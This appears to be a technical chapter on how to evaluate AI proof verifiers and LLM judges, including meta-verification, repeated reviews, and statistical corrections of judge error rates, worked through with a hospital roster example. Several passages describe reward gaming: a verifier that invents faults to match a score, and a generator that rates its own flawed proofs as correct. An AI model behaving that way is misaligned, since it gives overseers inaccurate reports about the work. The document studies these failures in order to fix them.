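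Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website with mathematics competition material. A model that hadn't specialised in proofs wrote solutions and revised them over several rounds. Experts then scored a random sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

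The researchers used these scores to train a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and gives a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where format is 1 if the reply is laid out as required and 0 otherwise. The verifier doesn't see a reference solution.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the fault the verifier describes is real. If an expert gave a proof 0, the verifier earns full reward for any analysis that also ends in 0. A verifier that roughly detects that a proof is weak, but can't locate the fault, can therefore invent one. Anyone who then tried to repair the proof from its analysis would be working on the wrong step.

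Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the alleged faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it alleges are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The table shows the effect, assuming the meta-verifier's ratings are correct.

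| Expert's score for the proof | Verifier's analysis | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Describes the real error, gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Invents a fatal error, gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Finds nothing wrong, gives 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Invents a small gap, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Finds nothing wrong, gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held out from training, while its scores remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the increase could therefore reflect errors in the meta-verifier's ratings rather than better analyses. Ratings from experts would have shown whether the analyses had improved.

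The meta-verifier also ignores errors that the verifier misses. Its instructions are to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises the verifier for missing an error.

### How many reviews to run

Because a single review can miss a subtle error, a developer might run several reviews and reject the proof if any of them finds a fault. Suppose each review catches a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly faults a sound proof 5% of the time. If eight reviews are independent, all of them miss a flaw with probability 0.4⁸, or 0.07%. But this rule also rejects a sound proof with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

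Meta-verification can reduce the share of sound proofs that are rejected. Suppose it discards 80% of invented faults and confirms 95% of real ones. Each review then produces a confirmed objection to 57% of flawed proofs and 1% of sound ones. The rule now rejects 7.7% of sound proofs and accepts 0.12% of flawed ones.

Shao and colleagues use a stricter version of this idea to label new proofs without experts. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a score of 1. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

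The table compares these rules using the rates above, with n = 8, k = 2 and, for simplicity, the same score for every objection to a proof.

| Rule | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Proofs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 40% | 5% | None |
| Eight reviews, any objection rejects | 0.07% | 34% | None |
| Eight reviews, any confirmed objection rejects | 0.12% | 7.7% | None |
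| Eight reviews, two confirmed objections reject and one sets aside | 0.12% | 0.3% | 1.2% of flawed, 7.5% of sound |

Setting aside the proofs on which reviews disagree makes the labels much cleaner, but those proofs are probably among the most useful for training. The hospital could send notes on which reviews disagree to a manager. Checking one alleged fault in a note takes less time than reading the whole note for faults, and Shao and colleagues found that models also learn to check alleged faults from fewer examples.

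All of these figures assume that the reviews' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the reviews miss many more flaws. Suppose the verifier has a blind spot for 10% of flaws and catches each of the others two-thirds of the time. A single review still catches 60% of flaws, but eight reviews together now miss 10.0%, about 150 times as many as if their errors were independent. Meta-verification can't recover the missed flaws, because no review reports them for it to check. The automatic rule would label proofs with only these flaws as correct, and the next verifier would learn to accept them.

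Correlation has the opposite effect on sound proofs. If the same 5% of sound proofs always attract false objections, eight reviews reject 5% of them, rather than the 34% they would reject if the errors were independent. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification (2026)* describes models mistaking harmless notation from a specialised field for an error. Every review of a proof that uses such notation might raise the same objection.

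### Rejecting on the first objection

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested rejecting a proof after a single objection, without meta-verification. In the simplest version, a model reads the whole proof several times. A second version splits the proof into short passages and reviews each one in the context of the whole. The third, progressive version reviews the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stops when it finds an error. This saves computation because proofs with obvious mistakes never reach the detailed stages.

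The table shows results on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Balanced F1, which EvalGen calls "alignment", is the harmonic mean of the TPR and 1 − FPR.

| Method | Balanced F1, GPT-5-mini | Cost per proof | Balanced F1, Qwen3-30B | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 0.78 | $0.006 | 0.52 | $0.001 |
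| Twelve reviews of the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.071 | 0.77 | $0.018 |
| Progressive, up to seven reviews | 0.85 | $0.014 | 0.79 | $0.005 |

For GPT-5-mini, the progressive method raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%. Majority voting barely changed the result, because it discards an error reported in only one or two reviews.

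The results with twelve reviews also show that the reviews are far from independent. One review by GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of correct proofs, so twelve independent reviews would all accept only 38% of them. But a balanced F1 of 0.87 requires a TPR of at least 77%. The false objections must therefore have clustered on the same proofs, which is why rejecting a proof after a single objection can work.

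Some of those objections were valid. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejected proofs that the benchmark's graders had marked as correct.

| Model | Critical error found | Minor error found | Objection unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

According to this review, the stronger models had often found critical errors that the human graders missed. The researchers conclude that the benchmark underestimates strong verifiers. That is plausible, but they rechecked only the labels that the verifier had contradicted, and correcting those could only raise its score. The small model's objections were nearly all unfounded, so a developer with a weak judge needs meta-verification much more.

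Pessimistic verification also improved problem solving when a model used the objections to revise its proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems without pessimistic verification, 17 with twelve reviews per proof, and 22 with the progressive method. These scores come from six problems, and the score on one of them fell from 6 to 4 with both methods, so the difference between 17 and 22 is weak evidence that the progressive method is better.

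*AdvancedMathBench (2026)* combines the two approaches. It trains a verifier with a reward from a meta-verifier, then accepts a proof only if it passes all eight reviews. The pipeline scored 82.1 on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, Rough F1, and substantially outperformed GPT-5.5.

### A generator that overrates its own proofs

After building a verifier, Shao and colleagues trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. They also wanted the generator to find and fix its own mistakes. But when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof using outside criticism, so an inability to understand the errors doesn't fully explain this failure.

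The paper doesn't test what caused this leniency. It probably arose partly because the generator was rewarded for its proofs but not for assessing them honestly. A generator may also repeat its original misunderstanding when it rereads the proof.

To correct the leniency, the researchers added the self-assessment to the reward. If s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's own score, then

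reward = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·(meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment)

provided that the reply follows the required format.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the proof correct | 1.00 |
| 1 | Invents a fatal error | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Describes the gap, gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls the proof correct | 0.50 |
| 0 | Describes the error, gives 0 | 0.24 |
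| 0 | Calls the proof correct | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error earns a reward of 0.24 and hiding it earns nothing, but repairing the proof earns far more, so training encourages the generator to look for errors before it finishes. The formula also gives full reward to a wrong proof if the verifier accepts it and the generator calls it correct. Because training makes the generator's self-assessments agree with the verifier, their accuracy is limited by the verifier's.

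Shao and colleagues repeated the process several times, each time training the verifier first and then starting the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of writing and checking proofs. As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the automatic labelling rule turned the new proofs into training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

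A proof assistant can also supply labels without experts. *LeanPRM (2026)* has a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. Lean checks the formal step, and the result is used to label the ordinary-language step. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs for training verifiers that read natural language. Unlike labels from DeepSeek's verifier, these don't inherit an earlier judge's systematic errors, but they can be wrong when the two versions of a step differ in meaning. Few domains outside mathematics have a comparable formal checker.

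### Results from the verifier and from experts

DeepSeek's verifier graded some of the published results, and human experts graded others.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league | DeepSeek's verifier | Higher average scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of self-revision |
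| IMO 2025, 6 problems | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, 6 problems | Experts | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of points |
| Putnam 2024, 12 undergraduate problems | Experts | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half, close to it on the harder half |

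The comparison on the in-house problems is weak evidence that the researchers' generator is better than GPT-5 or Gemini, because only the generator had been trained to satisfy this verifier. The verifier also graded the proofs for the shortlisted problems. The proofs that the generator rated highest among 32 attempts scored higher than the average attempt, which shows that its ratings agreed with the verifier's but not that either was correct.

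The experts' grades are much stronger evidence. For the three competitions, they graded proofs from a very large search. The system began with 64 proofs of each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times, then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 reviews, for at most 16 rounds. For every problem that the experts counted as fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 reviews. On the other problems, the generator usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. So the verifier was good enough to guide a search to correct proofs of very hard problems, at least when it could review each proof dozens of times.

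These grades don't measure the verifier's error rates, and the paper doesn't report its TPR or FPR against expert scores, or how many wrong proofs passed all 64 reviews. It says that "quality checks" found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but gives no figures. It also omits the number of proofs the experts scored, the number of analyses they rated, and the values of n, m and k. The hospital can copy the method, but it can't tell from these results whether a few hundred labels would be enough to start it.

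## Estimating a verifier's error rates from few labels

The roster checker's TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.04 were estimates from a small audit split. The hospital took a random sample of 150 rosters that its model had written for ordinary requests, and the managers labelled 50 of them correct and 100 wrong. The checker accepted 45 of the correct rosters and 4 of the wrong ones. Its true rates could differ from these estimates enough to change what the hospital can safely do with accepted rosters.

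### What 150 labels can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that remain plausible after the audit. The exact interval for the FPR runs from 1.1% to 9.9%. If the checker's true FPR were 9.9%, it would accept four or fewer of 100 wrong rosters only 2.5% of the time. If the true FPR were 1.1%, it would accept four or more only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives 78.2% to 96.7% for the TPR.

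The table shows how this affects precision when 30% of rosters are correct, as on ordinary requests, and when 5% are correct, as on hard requests.

| Rates used | TPR | FPR | Precision at p = 30% | Precision at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst end of both intervals | 78.2% | 9.9% | 77% | 29% |
| Audit estimates | 90% | 4% | 91% | 54% |
| Best end of both intervals | 96.7% | 1.1% | 97% | 82% |

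Both intervals contain their true rates in at least 90% of audits, and in those audits the precision lies between the values in the top and bottom rows. On hard requests, the hospital can't tell whether most of the accepted rosters are right.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the FPR. Even if the hospital knew the TPR was exactly 90%, the precision on hard requests could be anywhere from 32% to 81%, because the FPR estimate depends on only four accepted rosters.

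Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to compare ways of calculating intervals from 15 to 100 examples. For a single pass rate, he recommends the Wilson interval, which here gives 1.6–9.8% for the FPR and 79–96% for the TPR, close to the exact results. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the labelled examples, because they were too narrow in nearly all his tests. In the extreme case where the checker accepted none of the wrong rosters in the sample, it would accept none in any resample either, so the bootstrap interval for the FPR would run from zero to zero.

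All of these methods assume the examples are independent. Suppose the 150 rosters were five attempts at each of 30 requests. If the checker's errors on attempts at the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 150 labels give about as much information as 50 labels on rosters from separate requests. The hospital should label only one roster per request where it can, and draw them from many requests.

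### Showing that false positives are rare

Suppose the hospital wants to post accepted rosters without a manager reading them, and requires an FPR below 1%. If the FPR were exactly 1%, the checker would reject all of n wrong rosters with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, the hospital must therefore test the checker on 299 wrong rosters and find no false acceptances.

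By the rule of three, an error that never occurs in n trials has a rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the checker had accepted none of the 100 wrong rosters in the audit, the hospital could have claimed an FPR below about 3%, but not below 1%.

A good checker can easily fail this test. One with a true FPR of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299 wrong rosters. If the hospital decides in advance to allow one false acceptance, it needs 473 wrong rosters.

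The number of labels needed also depends on how often the generator is wrong. When 70% of rosters are wrong, the managers have to label about 430 to find 299 wrong ones. If the generator got 90% right, they would have to label about 3,000. The hospital could get 299 wrong rosters quickly by planting errors in correct ones, but the result would apply only to planted errors.

### The best of many candidates

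Choosing the checker with the highest score biases its estimated accuracy upward, and these intervals don't account for that. Suppose a model writes 60 checkers, each right on 80% of rosters, and the hospital compares them on 50 labelled examples. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be 92% on average. The usual 95% interval for 46 right answers out of 50 runs from 81% to 98%, which excludes the checker's true accuracy of 80%.

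Checkers from the same model probably share many errors, which reduces the bias. Sixty identical checkers would all get the same score, so picking one would add no bias. But the hospital seldom knows how similar its checkers' errors are.

An untouched audit split removes the bias, so the winner will score 80% on it on average. The split works only once, because if the hospital dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same split, it is using the audit labels to choose. Arawjo observes that tools for building model judges rarely keep selection labels and audit labels separate.

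Comparing fewer candidates also helps. The best of 10 such checkers would score 88% on average. The hospital can shorten the list without using labels by dropping checkers that crash or that almost always give the same verdict as another checker on the list. Using more examples has a similar effect. The best of 60 checkers would score about 86% on 200 examples.

If labels are too scarce for a separate audit split, the hospital can use cross-validation. It divides the 50 examples into five groups of ten. For each group, it picks the checker that does best on the other 40 examples and scores that checker on the group. It then averages the five scores. The average here would again be about 80%, because each checker is scored on examples that weren't used to choose it.

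Cross-validation measures a procedure for choosing checkers, though, and the five rounds may pick different checkers. If a model also repairs the checkers, it has to start the repairs over in each round without seeing the held-out group, which a person who has already read all 50 examples can't do.

The hospital can also keep the biased score and widen the interval. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple comparisons, divides the permitted 5% error among the 60 candidates, so each gets a 99.92% interval. For the checker with 46 right answers, the lower end falls from 81% to 72%. The interval now includes the checker's true accuracy, but it's much less informative.

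Arawjo recommends a similar correction for intervals. He found that the Romano–Wolf procedure works well for testing whether one candidate beats another when there are at least 30 examples. It allows for correlation between the candidates' scores, so it is less strict when the candidates are similar. Neither method can easily account for repairs, because nobody has a complete list of the checkers the model might have written in response to different examples.

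### From many verdicts to a true success rate

Someone deciding whether to keep using the model wants to know what share of its rosters are correct. An imperfect checker can be much more useful for estimating that share than for helping a ward manager judge whether one accepted roster is correct. Over many rosters, the checker's errors average out to a predictable amount that the hospital can subtract, but this doesn't reveal which accepted rosters are wrong.

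*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges' scores with workers' ratings and used some of those ratings to recalibrate the scores. Recalibration nearly eliminated the average bias, but the best recalibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Predicting the same constant for every item, without any judge, removed the average bias about as well.

The standard correction for the overall share comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If p is the true share of correct outputs, the share that the verifier accepts is

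acceptance = p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR = FPR + p·(TPR − FPR)

Solving for p gives

p = (acceptance − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of the rosters in a new batch of hard requests. With the audit estimates, the true share of correct rosters is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 7%. Out of 1,000 rosters, about 70 are correct. The checker accepts 63 of those and 37 wrong ones, so an accepted roster has only a 63% chance of being correct.

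Uncertainty in the error rates makes this estimate uncertain too. If the checker accepted 10% of rosters, an FPR of 9.9% would mean that almost none were correct, while an FPR of 1.1% would mean that 10% were. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval that combines the uncertainty in the TPR, the FPR and the acceptance rate. For the hospital's figures, the interval runs from about 1% to 11%, even if the checker has judged an unlimited number of rosters.

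The managers could have labelled 150 hard rosters directly and got an interval about as wide. Lee and colleagues work out when corrected verdicts give a better estimate than direct labelling with the same number of labels. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs needs an accuracy above about 85%, or a J above 0.71, and even then the corrected estimate is better only for some values of p. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of model responses. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

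The roster checker meets it easily on ordinary requests. By the same formula, each label used to correct the verdicts is worth nearly three used to estimate p directly. At a true share of 7%, the advantage shrinks to about 15%. The correction is still attractive if the hospital already has the labels, since it can apply the same 150 to batch after batch as long as the checker's error rates don't change.

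### Correcting verdicts with a labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the TPR or FPR. The hospital runs the checker on a large set of rosters, and the managers label a small random sample of the same kind of roster. On that sample, the hospital subtracts the share the managers accept from the share the checker accepts. It then subtracts this difference from the checker's acceptance rate on the large set.

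Suppose the checker accepts 10% of 2,000 unlabelled hard rosters. The managers label another 100. Of these, 8 are correct and the checker accepts 11, so its acceptance rate is 3 points too high in this sample. The PPI estimate of the share of hard rosters that are correct is therefore 10% − 3%, or 7%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the verdicts get:

estimate = labelled share correct + λ·(acceptance on the unlabelled set − acceptance on the labelled set)

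Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, which here would give 8%. The best λ depends on how well the verdicts predict the labels. For the roster checker on these requests, the best λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 8% + 0.6 × (10% − 11%), or 7.4%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive each method's large-sample variance. By their formulas, 100 labels on the hard requests would be worth about 104 with Rogan–Gladen, 136 with PPI and 203 with PPI++. Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the checker's error rates and ignores the share of labelled rosters that are correct, which is itself an estimate of p.

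The gain from PPI depends on the squared correlation between verdicts and labels, which is about 0.53 for the checker on hard requests. Arawjo suggests that PPI is worth using when this figure is at least about 0.4, where each label is as useful as roughly one and a half labels without PPI, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judges in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* reached at most 0.085, so their verdicts could reduce the standard error of an estimate by only about 4%.

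### What the simulations found

Three sets of simulations tested these methods on artificial verdicts for which the researchers knew the truth. Lee and colleagues first published theirs in November 2025, and Chen and colleagues followed in January 2026. In May 2026, Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* added comparisons between two generators.

| Simulation | Quantity to estimate | Verifier | Labels |
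|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | One generator's accuracy, from 0% to 100% | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | 200, with 1,000 unlabelled outputs |
| Chen and colleagues | One generator's accuracy, from 10% to 90% | TPR 0.6–0.8, FPR 0.2–0.4 | About 20, 100 or 200 out of 2,000 outputs |
| Fiedler | A 5-point difference between two generators | Equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, with varying J | One set for both generators, or one for each |

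All three found that the verifier's raw acceptance rate is a poor estimate of true accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' 10,000 runs, intervals that treated the raw rate as the true accuracy almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected Rogan–Gladen intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

Simulations give conflicting results on how useful Rogan–Gladen is. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 runs per setting, it was noticeably biased with 20 labels. When the TPR was 0.6 and the FPR 0.4, its intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals.

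Much of the difference comes from the denominator, TPR − FPR, which is Youden's J. A verifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has a J of 0.2, so the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by five. For this verifier, with ten correct and ten wrong outputs labelled, the estimated J has a 24% chance of being zero or negative, which makes the formula undefined or reverses its direction. Lee and colleagues' verifier had a J of 0.6, and they ensured that 100 outputs of each kind were labelled. Chen and colleagues chose outputs to label at random, so when 10% of outputs were correct, a sample of 20 had about a 12% chance of containing no correct outputs.

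Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes, labelling about 10% of three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons. The average Rogan–Gladen interval for a model's win rate was 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as intended.

PPI++ can perform poorly with few labels because it has to estimate λ from them. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that PPI++ can do worse than an estimate from the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that PPI++ beats that estimate only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels.

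More flexible corrections can also fail. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested one that fits a rising step function to the verifier's scores. With 20 labels, the correction's intervals contained the true value only 81–87% of the time. Arawjo's software does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 labels, and the evidence suggests that 15 is a bare minimum.

The methods also need different kinds of labelled sample. PPI needs labels on a random sample of the outputs whose accuracy the hospital wants to know, so its estimate would be wrong if the hospital used its audit split of ordinary rosters to correct the verdicts on hard ones. In that split the checker accepted 49 of 150 rosters (32.7%), and 33.3% of the 150 were correct, so PPI would add 0.7 points to the 10% acceptance rate on hard rosters and estimate 10.7%. Rogan–Gladen gives 7%, which is right as long as the checker's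 TPR and FPR are the same on hard rosters as on ordinary ones.

To simulate this kind of change, Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy at 50% and varied the share of correct outputs in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased whenever that share differed from 50%, while Rogan–Gladen did not. But they kept the verifier's TPR and FPR fixed, whereas Fiedler simulated changes in those rates.

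Fiedler estimated the verifier's error rates on one generator's outputs and used them for two generators. When the verifier's J (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) was 0.3 for the first generator and 0.6 for the second, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave a less accurate estimate of the difference between the generators than the raw acceptance rates did. PPI++ with separate labels for each generator remained comparatively accurate.

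PPI++ is the best choice of the three if the managers can label a random sample of the rosters in question. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when only old labels are available and there is good reason to think the checker's error rates haven't changed.

### What makes old error rates wrong

A new generator is the most obvious reason for the rates to change. Suppose the hospital switches to a new model that also gets 30% of ordinary rosters right but makes subtler mistakes, so the checker's FPR rises from 4% to 12%. The checker now accepts 35.4% of rosters. Using the old rates, Rogan–Gladen estimates that 36.5% are correct, and the hospital would conclude that the new model is better. In general, the error in the estimate is

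(p·change in TPR + (1−p)·change in FPR) / old J

Fiedler found a real case in which this reversed a comparison. Two judges assessed the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead from this judge's verdicts.

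| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ got the direction right, and even its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator before reusing any error rates. In biology, the estimated J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against reusing one generator's error rates for the other.

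Such a check can miss changes that matter. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, and the interval excluded zero. The hospital would have the same problem. If it found 4 false acceptances among 100 wrong rosters from the old model and 8 among 100 from the new one, it couldn't rule out that the FPR was unchanged.

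Zhou and colleagues looked at why better generators are harder to judge. Weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that a judge can spot without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Training a model against the verifier can also change the verifier's error rates.

Harder tasks affect the TPR more. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct response. On hard problems, judges had made this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct response. A roster checker doesn't solve the problem itself, but hard requests may include arrangements that its author never considered, such as a nurse on loan from another ward.

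The correction can also produce impossible numbers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied Rogan–Gladen to groups of examples easier than the set it had used to measure the judges' error rates. Of 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole confidence interval was too. On harder tasks the same mistake would make the estimates too low, which is harder to notice because a figure of 20% instead of 30% is still plausible.

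Error rates can also differ between kinds of task at a single point in time. The table shows how Gemma 4 31B, the other judge in Fiedler's experiment, assessed Qwen's answers in four subjects.

| Subject | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.919 | 0.248 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.975 | 0.447 | 0.53 |
| Law | 0.850 | 0.363 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | 0.512 | 0.085 | 0.43 |

If Qwen answered half of a set of engineering questions correctly, the judge would accept about 30% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on mathematics would give an estimated accuracy of 8%.

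An average error rate over all types is reliable only while the mix of types stays the same. If the roster checker's FPR is 10% for wards with many part-time staff and 2% for other wards, it averages 4% when a quarter of the wrong rosters come from the first group. If half do, the average rises to 6%, even though the FPR for each group is unchanged.

Confidence intervals don't account for errors caused by wrong labels. If the managers carelessly mark 5% of correct rosters as wrong, the checker will accept most of those rosters, and each acceptance will count as a false positive. On ordinary requests, its measured FPR would be 5.8% instead of 4%.

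Labels can also mislead if the managers didn't choose which rosters to label at random. Arawjo's tests with PPI kept their intended error rates when he chose the labelled items at random, but not always when he didn't. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists variants for non-random samples, but these generally require knowing how the items' features affected which ones were chosen.

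### Choosing which groups to sample

In a purely random sample, most of the labels can go to uninformative cases. If 5% of hard rosters are correct, a random sample of 150 would include only about 12 that the checker accepts, so the hospital could estimate the checker's precision on hard requests only to within about 28 percentage points.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and takes a random sample from each. The hospital could first run the checker on 2,000 hard rosters, then have the managers label 75 that it accepted and 75 that it rejected. This would give the precision to within about 11 points, and the hospital could use it to answer the ward manager's question about a single accepted roster without needing the TPR, the FPR or p.

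The hospital then has to weight the groups by their true sizes, because the checker accepts only about 8% of hard rosters but accepted rosters make up half of the labelled sample. Without the weights, the hospital would estimate that 27% of the model's hard rosters are correct instead of 5%, and that the checker's FPR is about 31% instead of 4%.

This sample also gives a poor estimate of the TPR. Only about 10 of the 1,834 rejected rosters are correct, so the managers will probably find none among the 75 they label. If so, by the rule of three, up to 4% of the rejected rosters, or about 70, could still be correct. The checker accepted 90 correct rosters, so its TPR could be as low as 56%. This uncertainty doesn't matter if the hospital only wants to know whether accepted rosters are safe, but if it wants to know how many good rosters the checker rejects, it should label more of the rejected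 ones.

For Rogan–Gladen, the ideal is to choose how many correct and how many wrong outputs to label. Lee and colleagues' rule is that the ratio of wrong to correct should be about

(1/acceptance − 1)·√(FPR / (1 − TPR))

With 150 labels and an acceptance rate of 10%, the hospital should use about 22 correct rosters and 128 wrong ones. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot sample, such as ten of each, to get rough error rates, then set the ratio. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split. But the managers can't tell which rosters are correct until they have labelled them. On hard requests, they would have to read about 440 to find 22 correct ones, unless they already had labelled rosters similar to the new ones.

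Dividing the sample by task type guards against changes in the mix of tasks. The hospital could estimate separate error rates for part-time wards and for other wards, correct each group's acceptance rate, and combine the results according to the current mix. Lee and colleagues suggest doing the same for groups such as short and long responses. PPI also has stratified versions.

Each group needs enough labels of its own. If the hospital split its 100 wrong rosters evenly among four types of ward and the checker accepted one in each group, every group would have an estimated FPR of 4%, with an interval from 0.1% to 20%. To show that the FPR is below 1% on every type, the hospital would need 299 wrong rosters from each, or 1,196 in all, with no false acceptances. With a few hundred labels, it can use two or three groups at most, and it should choose groups for which it has a specific reason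 to expect the checker to behave differently.

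## Verifier errors under selection and training

The audit measured the roster checker on a random sample of rosters, but the hospital will post only rosters that the checker accepted, perhaps after many rejections. If the hospital also trains the model with the checker, later rosters will come from a model that has learned what the checker accepts. Both selection and training can make the checker's mistakes much more common than they were in the audit.

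### Sampling until an output passes

The simplest way to use the checker is to keep asking the model for rosters until one passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, and let a be the chance that the checker accepts it, so a = p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR. If every attempt has the same p, then after n attempts

P(an attempt has passed) = 1 − (1−a)ⁿ

P(the hospital has a correct roster) = precision × [1 − (1−a)ⁿ]

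The precision doesn't depend on n, so more attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts one, but don't make an accepted attempt more likely to be correct. The table shows this for hard requests, where p is 5%, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.04.

| Attempts allowed | No roster accepted | Correct roster accepted | Wrong roster accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 42% | 31% | 27% |
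| 30 | 7% | 50% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 54% | 46% |

With a perfect checker, sampling 100 rosters would give the hospital a correct one 99.4% of the time. With this checker, that rate can't exceed 54%, however many rosters the hospital samples.

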